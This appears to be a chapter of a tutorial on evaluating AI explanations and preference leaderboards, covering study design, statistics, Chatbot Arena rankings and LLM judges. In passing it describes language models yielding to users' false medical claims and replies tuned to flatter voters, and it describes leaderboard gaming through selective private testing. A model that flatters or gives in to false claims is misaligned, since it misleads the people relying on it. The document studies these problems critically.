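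*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, people who know the work carry out the real task or part of it. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations without human participants, using a formula such as comprehensiveness. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formulas were most appropriate after human experiments had validated the kind of model or property the formulas reward.

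| What officers do | Level | Claim that a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more convincing of two explanations | Human-grounded | Officers find B more convincing | Whether B describes the model accurately |
| Predict the model's decision | Human-grounded | B helps officers anticipate the model | Whether busy officers would read B's explanations |
| Review applications | Application-grounded | Officers make fewer mistakes with B | Whether B helps with other tasks or models |

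Ratings, like choices, support only a narrow kind of claim. When online participants rated counterfactual explanations of mushrooms and heart disease, their ratings showed how satisfied they were with the explanations but not how useful the explanations were.

Prediction comes in two versions. In forward simulation, the participant sees an application and an explanation and predicts the decision. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees all three and predicts the decision on an altered application. The altered application makes it harder to read the answer off the explanation, which is a risk when an explanation begins "refused because". (Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanation.)

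Participants' confidence can rise much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of that answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer. Because the explanation always came second, a second look at the question may also have contributed to both increases.

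### When people prefer the less helpful explanations

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and in a decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Every participant who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session, and the order varied between participants.

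In the prediction task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 183. In the decision task, participants judged the fat content themselves. The researchers recruited 113 people and kept 102. Of those kept, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| Outcome | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
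|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: share preferring this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: share preferring this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed between the tasks. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists but caught the AI's errors more often with the similar meals. A developer who had asked them which explanations they liked would have chosen the worse kind for catching errors, and the prediction scores would have shown no difference between the two.

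Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but they can judge a meal without reading them. An in-person study gave this idea some support. Of 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. But a split of 8 to 3 could easily be chance. The reversal also comes from comparing separate groups, who received different pay and slightly different explanations. The researchers repeated both online experiments and report the same main results, so the reversal is less likely to be a fluke, but its cause is still uncertain.

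### Explanations that add no information

People may also be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with what they call placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no new information. They recruited 189 Americans online and assigned 63 to each of three groups. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should claim their Social Security pension to receive the most money in total.

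Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age to claim after each. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic explanations, such as a statement that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The third received actionable ones, such as a statement that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations.

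The average error per choice on the test was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was clear (p = 0.0025). The difference between actionable explanations and none was less clear, as it was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not for the size of the errors (p = 0.073).

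Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but only one of their three survey measures supports this. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent, meaning that the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). Two of the three statements in that measure were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and only one mentioned its explanations. For satisfaction with the practice section and for the explanations' perceived helpfulness, they found neither a significant difference nor equivalence. People who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to make fewer test errors (correlation −0.32). The experiment therefore shows that liking an agent is a poor guide to what people learn from it, but other questions about satisfaction may still be useful.

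### Setting up a fair comparison

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that illustrates most of the choices the loan team faces. Its 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A planted peak or valley determined the class, but each line had other bumps of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look. Each group's heatmaps covered either 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region. The groups correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's decisions respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

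**Participants** should resemble the people the claim is about. Baer and colleagues recruited graduates online, which suited an abstract task in which nobody had relevant experience. The loan team wants to make a claim about loan officers, who may notice an absurd reason that an online volunteer would accept.

**Comparison condition.** Comparing explanation methods A and B shows which is better, but both could be worse than no explanation. Adding a group that gets no explanations would reveal this. Adding a group that gets placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no information, would show whether B's content matters or only the presence of some text. Baer and colleagues gave every group a heatmap, so they can't tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing against explanations written by people.

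The team should assign methods to officers at random. If officers choose their own, the keenest may choose B, and their skill will make B look better than it is. The team can give each officer one method or have each officer use both. Having each officer use both requires fewer people, because it compares officers with themselves, but what they learn from one method can affect how they use the other. Half the officers should therefore start with A and half with B, and each officer should use the two methods on different applications.

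**Concealment.** Loan officers who know that the team invented B may rate it too favorably. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) gave neutral labels to the two interfaces it compared and hid which AI model had written the explanations. Its 16 participants could still have guessed which interface was new, because the new one had interactive charts and the other resembled a spreadsheet. The loan team can hide the method more easily if A and B both highlight words, because the explanations can look identical in style. Whoever scores written answers shouldn't know which method was used either.

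**Practice items.** If participants don't practice first, a study partly measures how quickly they learn the interface. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice charts with feedback, then measured their accuracy on 20 more without it. A study's claim should specify the amount of practice, because an explanation that confuses people on the first day may help them after a month.

Buçinca and colleagues used attention checks, such as "What color is the sky?", and removed people who failed. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and misunderstand the task. To catch the second group, Baer and colleagues gave a comprehension check before assigning people to groups, and turned away anyone who failed it twice.

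**Exclusions.** Removing people after assignment can create a difference between the groups. Suppose each group has 80 careful officers who get 70% of decisions right and 20 careless ones who get 50%, so both groups average 66%. If B's long explanations cause all its careless officers to fail an attention check, while A's careless officers pass, excluding those who failed raises B's average to 70% and leaves A's at 66%. The team should report results with and without exclusions, and set the rules in advance. Pre-registration lets others check that the rules were set in advance.

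### Many ratings of a few items

After collecting the data, the team has to choose the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one observation. The wrong choice can make weak evidence look strong.

In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations got 74% of answers right, compared with 68% for people who saw recommendations alone (p = 0.02). That test treated the answers as independent, although 84 people had given 24 answers each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, if only because some people know more about food. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

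1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15, and the test statistic falls from 5.10 to about 2.4, well below the roughly 4 needed for significance. The comparison of similar meals with ingredient lists doesn't have this problem, because its test counted the 65 people who saw both.

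Correlation between items also reduces the effective sample size. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how language models yield to users' false medical claims, describes a sample of 480 items, 48 from each of ten medical questions. If the correlation ρ between items from the same question is 0.1, the design effect is 5.7 and the 480 items are worth about 84 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 20. The researchers allowed for this when they chose the sample size.

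Suppose 300 officers each rate how much better B's explanation is than A's for the same ten applications. The team has 3,000 ratings, but it has seen B work on only ten applications. If B's true advantage varies between applications with a standard deviation of 1, and individual ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is:

√(1²/10 + 2²/3,000) = 0.32

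The uncertainty would stay at 0.32 even with a million officers, because almost all of it comes from the choice of applications. Spreading the same 3,000 ratings over 300 applications reduces it to √(1/300 + 4/3,000) = 0.07. The ten-application study can precisely estimate what officers think of those ten explanations, but it provides little evidence about what they would think of explanations for other applications.

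Researchers can report the precision of a study's overall result separately from the precision of each item's score. *SHOE* (2026), which tests a metric for comparing descriptions of how people interact with objects in images, uses 500 pairs of descriptions and five raters for each. The number of pairs determines the precision of the correlation between the metric and the ratings (0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.83). The number of raters determines the precision of each pair's average rating (a standard error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4). Raters also have habits, such as harshness, that affect every item they score. When the analysis in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, p-values rose, and the best number of raters per item increased from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

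### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. The team has to decide on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose that officers get 60% of decisions right with A, and the team would adopt B if it raised this to 70%. Each officer makes one decision with one method. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

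n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is how many standard errors the observed difference must be from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 adds enough margin for the result to be significant 80% of the time. With 0.7 and 0.6, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 353, so the team needs about 350 officers per group, or 700 in all. To detect 70% against 65%, the team would need nearly 1,400 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

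Few banks can spare 700 officers, but each officer can make more than one decision. If each makes 20 and the correlation between one officer's decisions is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 20 decisions give as much information as about seven independent ones. Around 50 officers per group are then enough. If the correlation is 0.3, the team needs about 120 per group. The team also needs many different applications, for the reasons above.

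With only 50 officers per group making one decision each, the team would have about an 18% chance of detecting the ten-point difference. The observed difference would have to be at least 19 points to be significant, so any significant result in B's favour would make its advantage look almost twice as large as it is. Some researchers report low power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests metrics for whether two legal sentences mean the same, gives the power of its comparison between the two best metrics as 0.33, which means it would miss a real difference of the assumed size two times out of three.

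Power calculations also rest on guesses. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would give 80% power to detect a drop of 8.6 points in a one-sided test if scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. But in the group with perfect heatmaps the standard deviation was 23.7, because some people did very well and others barely beat chance. With the spread they found, the comparison between 100% and 85% had 80% power only for drops of about 10 points or more. The observed drop was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. They rightly called this inconclusive. A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. To show that, a team has to choose a margin and rule out larger differences.

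When a study design is too complicated for a simple sample-size formula, researchers can simulate the whole study instead. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) generated artificial data many times and counted how often the analysis recovered the correct ranking of the systems. With 80 participants, the analysis recovered it 92% of the time. The study recruited 106 participants, who made 3,180 valid judgements.

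### Agreement beyond chance

Some outcomes need human scoring. The team might ask officers to explain in their own words why the model refused an application, then have two raters mark each answer as good or bad. Agreement on 80 of 100 answers is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than it sounds if each rater calls 80% of the answers good. Two people marking answers at random at that rate would both say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

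Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. This low value reflects a real problem, because when one rater called an answer bad, the other agreed only half the time. Each called 20 answers bad, but they agreed on only 10 of them. If each had called half of the answers good, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6.

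Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it is best reported alongside raw agreement. Two coders classified the rules described by participants in Baer and colleagues' study. They agreed on 86.5% of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.745. On the simpler question of whether an answer described only the heatmap, they agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to 0.841 because few answers did this, which made chance agreement high. Low agreement can also mean that raters disagree for good reasons, in which case more training would only hide the disagreement.

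### Reliable averages from unreliable raters

When raters give numerical scores, the team can average them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters will be from the reliability of a single rater, r, which is the correlation between two raters scoring the same items:

reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Suppose any two officers' scores for the clarity of explanations have a correlation of only 0.15. The average of 24 officers' scores has a reliability of 24 × 0.15 / (1 + 23 × 0.15) = 3.6 / 4.45 = 0.81. The averages from a second group of 24 similar officers would therefore correlate with the first group's at about 0.81, even though individual officers hardly agree.

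The team can use the same formula to work out how many raters to recruit. *PainterBench* (2026) applies it to ratings of the creativity of drawings, where reliability rises from 0.39 with one rater to 0.84 with the average of eight. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of ratings of meaning, an average rating would need about 14 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90 when the items appear without context, and 25 to 29 when they appear in context. The loan team would need 51 officers to reach 0.90.

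The team should report both figures. The 0.81 applies if the team ranks explanations by the average rating from 24 officers, and the 0.15 applies if the bank later asks one officer to approve each explanation.

### What agreement can't show

Raters can share an error, so neither kappa nor the reliability of an average shows that they are right. Suppose fluency accounts for 15% of the variation in individual scores and random noise accounts for the rest. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.15, and the average of 24 raters' scores has a reliability of 0.81. But if fluent explanations are no more faithful than clumsy ones, that average provides no information about faithfulness.

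Raters can also agree perfectly that a false explanation is convincing. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations concealed the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. Adding more questions to the survey doesn't solve this. In the heatmap study, answers to five questions about the explanations correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but at most 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI's decisions.

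An objective task outcome avoids some shared errors, because officers who like fluent prose don't catch more planted mistakes just by liking it. But a count of reported problems is objective only if someone verifies the problems. Hossain and colleagues didn't verify the problems that participants reported in ten minutes, which averaged 2.44 with the new interface and 1.69 with the old one, so an interface that made people suspicious of sound explanations would also have scored well. Even a verified outcome measures usefulness, not faithfulness. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of decisions correctly with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the feature that determined the class, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it.

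The team can also mix in deliberately wrong explanations and see whether officers notice. In the heatmap study, 59% of people with perfect heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those whose heatmaps covered only 55% of the right region, although they predicted little better than chance. This is strong evidence against relying on self-reported understanding in that task, but it concerns only one kind of error, a highlight in slightly the wrong place. Officers who spot a swapped or shifted explanation may still miss B's own errors, which could be subtler or more plausible.

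Experts are harder to fool about their own subject. Baer and colleagues describe a bird-identification study by Morrison and others in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts more than experts. But lending experts can't see how a model reached its decision, so they may reject a faithful explanation because the reason it gives looks absurd. The team could use models with planted rules to test whether lending experts recognise faithful explanations.

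## Measuring preferences when people disagree

Suppose the loan team shows officers pairs of explanations, one from method A and one from method B, and the officers choose B's in 64% of the pairs. The team could draw three different conclusions:

1. These officers chose B more often than A for these applications.
2. Loan officers in general would choose B more often than A.
3. B's explanations are better.

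The votes are enough to support the first claim if the team hid which method was which and counted every vote. For the second claim, the team also has to say which officers it means, recruit a sample that resembles them and use enough different applications. Officers who volunteer for a study of AI may like long explanations more than their colleagues do. The third claim depends on what "better" means. If it means that officers catch more mistakes, the team has to count mistakes, because people can prefer the method that helps them less, as in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. If it means only that officers prefer B, the third claim adds nothing to the second.

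Readers of a public chatbot leaderboard can easily jump from the first claim to the third. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one or for a tie. The site uses these votes to rank the models, and developers advertise their models' positions.

### From votes to ratings

Average win rates would make a poor ranking, because a mediocre model can win most of its votes if it mainly meets weak opponents. Chatbot Arena uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a rating R and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, the formula is:

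P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400))

If B's rating is 100 points higher than A's, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.56) = 0.64, so the officers' 64% corresponds to a gap of about 100 points. If a third method, C, is rated 100 points above B, the model predicts that C will beat A 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Software finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable.

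*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for trusting such ratings. The votes must be an unbiased sample. A chain of comparisons must connect every pair of models, or the votes can't determine the gap between them. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

A group can break the last condition even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose the officers fall into three equal groups:

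| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the officers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of ratings can represent this majority cycle, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three methods the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one method in each pair actually wins two thirds of the votes.

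When some pairs get more votes than others, the model's ranking depends on which pairs those are. If the team collects 900 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, A comes out 50 points above C and 100 points above B. If most of the votes were on B against C, B would come first. Giving each pair equal weight removes this effect, but the ranking still depends on which options are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of B would put A in first place, since A beats both copies. A team that publishes ratings should also publish the win rate for each pair, so that readers can look for cycles.

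### What a 60% win rate leaves out

Suppose 60% of officers slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. A paired comparison records 60 votes to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points for A. If a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 5, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, in favour of B. The second calculation also assumes that one officer's "strongly" means about the same as another's. But counting votes equally is also a choice, and it ignores how strongly each officer feels.

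The same 60% could also come from officers who all waver, each choosing A six times in ten, or from two camps that never change their minds. The team can tell which by asking each officer about several similar applications. If the officers waver, choosing either method does little harm. If there are two camps, the bank could let each officer use the method they prefer.

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes a related complaint about a chart from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. The chart reduces many people's varied judgements to a single win rate against GPT-3. She recommends reporting distributions instead of single verdicts.

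### Voters, prompts and rules

Suppose 70% of loan officers prefer A, but only 20% of applicants do. A sample of 80 officers and 20 applicants would give A 60 votes out of 100. A sample of 50 of each would give it 45. The results differ only because the samples contain different proportions of officers and applicants, and neither sample is wrong until the team specifies whose preferences it wants to measure.

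The choice of prompts can have the same effect if one model is better at coding and another at conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the operators began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons partway through. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The operators also have to decide which prompts are fair. In September 2025, they noticed that people were asking for pictures in a test where the models couldn't produce any. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes these requests from the ranking.

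Even with fixed voters and prompts, the rule for combining votes can decide the winner. Suppose 100 officers rank three methods:

| Officers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins if the team counts first choices. B wins if the team compares the methods in pairs, because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. C wins if the team drops B, which has the fewest first choices, and holds a vote between A and C. If each pair received the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ratings would put B first and A last, even though A has the most first choices.

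Scores that don't come from votes are just as sensitive to the scoring rule. Arena also ranks AI agents by how well they use a computer's command line. The old score counted how many turns an agent took to recover from a failed command, so an agent that never failed got no credit. In October 2026, Arena switched to counting failures per command, and many models changed rank.

### The best of 27 attempts

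Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model under anonymous names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. The leaderboard's operators, who replied to the paper, had one too.

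Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score, as when the loan team picks from a hundred versions of B. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage from private testing, but they report the results inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

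LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The response also says that the two identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise.

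That is true, but a company can exploit the noise. The intervals for the identical copies were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested ten identical copies with errors of that size and published the highest score, that score would be about 16 points too high on average, or about 21 points too high with 27 copies. Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes this error, but not any real difference in how much Arena's visitors like each version. LMArena thinks a benchmark should help developers find the version that people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will find the version that best suits Arena's visitors and prompts, which may be no better elsewhere.

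To test this, they trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that visitors would have voted the same way. The experiment is still concerning because it shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of prompt without improving much in general.

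The operators have since changed several of their policies. The middle column below comes from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026.

| Problem in 2025 | Policy in April 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores could include lucky votes from private tests | Scores of privately tested models are preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release | The policy doesn't say how many votes are enough |
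| Companies could test many versions and hide the losers | All providers may test several versions, if the system has room | There is no stated limit and no duty to publish every score |
| The operators had retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 | A public list records every retired model | The operators still decide which models to retire |
| Some companies' models appeared far more often than others' | Public models typically have equal chances, and the ratings correct for unequal ones | New and leading models can still appear more often |

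The fixes address lucky scores and secrecy about retired models. Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing the score of every version tested, but Arena hasn't adopted this. They also suggested limiting private versions to, for example, three at a time.

### Length, style and flattery

A visitor may vote for a reply because it is correct, or because it is longer, neatly formatted or flattering, and the vote looks the same in each case. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version separately and released more than 2,000 comparisons so that people could judge the replies themselves.

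The Bradley-Terry model can correct for some of these influences. When Arena added votes from ordinary chats, it found that visitors favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a term to the formula for each bias. Suppose the left-hand reply wins 53% of the time when two models are equally good, so that being on the left adds about 21 rating points. The software can estimate that advantage from all the votes and remove it from the ratings.

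An analyst can treat length in the same way, by adding a term for the difference in word count. But unlike being on the left, being longer can make a reply better, because it can contain more detail. If longer replies win partly because they are more complete, removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. The analyst can't tell from the votes how much of the effect to remove. Flattery is harder to adjust for, because someone first has to decide which replies are flattering, and people may sincerely enjoy a flattering reply that leads them to a worse decision. If the claim is only about which replies people choose, the analyst should leave the effect of flattery in.

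### Error, ambiguity and values

Raters may disagree about an item for at least three reasons. One of them may have misread it, the question may be unclear and they interpret it differently, or they may understand it the same way but care about different things. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* divides unclear questions into ambiguous ones, which lack context, and vague ones, which use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

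The team can get some idea of why the officers disagree by repeating or clarifying the question. If the same officers' answers change at random a week later, the cause is probably error. If clarifying the question reduces the disagreement, the question was unclear. Disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to come from differences in values or knowledge, and the officers' reasons may help to distinguish the two. Measures of agreement such as kappa can't show why people disagree, because they count disagreements the same way whatever their cause.

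In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that treats disagreement as error. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed chance of getting it wrong. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

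Suppose two officers say a document is genuine and a third says it is forged. Suppose also that the method's estimated accuracy is 60% for each of the first two and 90% for the third. If genuine and forged documents are equally common, the odds that this one is genuine are (0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25, a probability of 20%. The result goes against the majority, which is sensible if the estimates are right, because the document is in fact either genuine or forged and more accurate raters deserve more weight.

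It is much less sensible if the question is whether a refusal letter is respectful. If 80 officers usually say yes and 20 applicants usually say no, the method will tend to rate the applicants as poor judges of respect and give their answers little weight, which treats a difference in values as a set of mistakes. Like an average, it also can't detect an error that most raters share.

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement is often useful information, and that the idea of one true label for every item is a myth. In their approach, a researcher keeps the spread of answers, such as 80% yes and 20% no, and uses it to find unclear or contested items. Later researchers have trained and tested models on such spreads, known as soft labels. Keeping the spread preserves minority views, but it also preserves careless answers, so the researcher still has to check for errors. The spread also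 loses information if each rater could give only one answer.

### When gold labels pick the wrong judge

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this lost information affects the choice of an automated judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of human raters. Developers usually choose the judge that most often matches the gold labels. A gold label is the single label they treat as correct, often the one most raters chose.

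Suppose ten raters decide whether this reply to a refused applicant is demeaning: "Maybe try budgeting before you apply next time." Four say yes and six say no. At least two situations could produce these answers:

| What raters think | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 4 | 3 |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 6 | 4 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 3 |
| Forced to choose one | 4 yes, 6 no | 4 yes, 6 no |
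| Would accept "yes" | 4 | 6 |

In the second situation, one of the three undecided raters chose yes and two chose no. If the bank blocks any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call demeaning, it should allow this one in the first situation and block it in the second. The forced answers are identical in both situations, so the bank can't use them to tell which one it is in. The gold label is "no" in both, so a judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong either way.

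The team can fix this by asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the ticked answers a response set. An extra option for "both are reasonable" provides the same information here. In the second situation, the team would learn that 60% of raters accept "yes" and 70% accept "no", and it could compare these figures with the judge's own response sets. Raters may tick both answers to save effort, so the team still needs to check their attention. The cut-off of one half is also a policy decision.

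To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The existing ratings combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, and some raters who gave it might also have accepted "toxic". The number of such raters was unknown, so the researchers tried several values for it. The table shows how often two of the judges would have agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment.

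| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Choosing the judge by its agreement with gold labels always selected Sonnet 3.5. At an assumed share of 30%, Sonnet 3.5's decisions matched those of the human raters 34% less often, in relative terms, than Mistral Small's did. At 20% or less, Sonnet 3.5 was the better choice. The 34% figure therefore depends on a share the researchers had to assume. They defend the assumption by noting that the two judges closest to the human ratings gave response sets that imply shares of 32% and 44%, but those response sets came from models, not people.

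The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The range of tasks is better evidence that the problem is not limited to one dataset, but 31% is the worst case and the typical loss may be much smaller. In the earlier version's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change, including a better measure of agreement. A team with a small budget should therefore collect more than one rating per item.

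### Reporting a contested preference

The loan team can't remove disagreement about which explanations are better, but it can report the preferences so that outsiders can check the conclusions drawn from them. Suppose it asks 200 officers how strongly they prefer explanation A or B. It could report the result in four steps.

1. **Name the population.** The 200 officers are a random sample of those who review personal loans at one bank, and they judged explanations of 300 recent applications. The result may not hold for applicants or for business loans.
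2. **Give the distribution.** On a scale from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better), 100 officers answered +1, 20 answered +2, 10 answered −2 and 70 answered −3. The team should also give these figures separately for groups that might differ, such as new and experienced officers.
3. **State the aggregation rule and the reason for it.** The team chose majority vote before seeing the answers, because the bank will adopt one method and wants to give every officer an equal say. By this rule, A wins by 120 to 80.
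4. **Try another reasonable rule.** The average answer is −0.45, which favours B. The median is +1, which favours A.

The team can claim that most of the bank's officers prefer A, but not that officers prefer A overall, because that depends on whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one. Someone at the bank has to decide that, and can see from the figures that 70 officers think B is much better and none think A is much better.

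## Correcting automated judges with a small set of human labels

Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant a written explanation, and the loan team wants to know how many of 10,000 explanations tell the applicant what would have led to approval. An expert needs about five minutes to check one, so checking them all would take over 800 hours. An automated judge can check them all in an afternoon, and it passes 70% of them. The team then draws another 400 at random from the same pile, and both the experts and the judge check those.

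The judge's verdicts are plentiful but may be wrong more often in one direction than the other. The experts' labels are more trustworthy, but 400 of them leave a wide margin of error. Statistical methods exist for combining the two that work even if the judge is biased.

### What high agreement leaves out

These are the results for the 400 explanations that both checked:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
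|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 236 | 12 | 248 |
| Experts fail | 44 | 108 | 152 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

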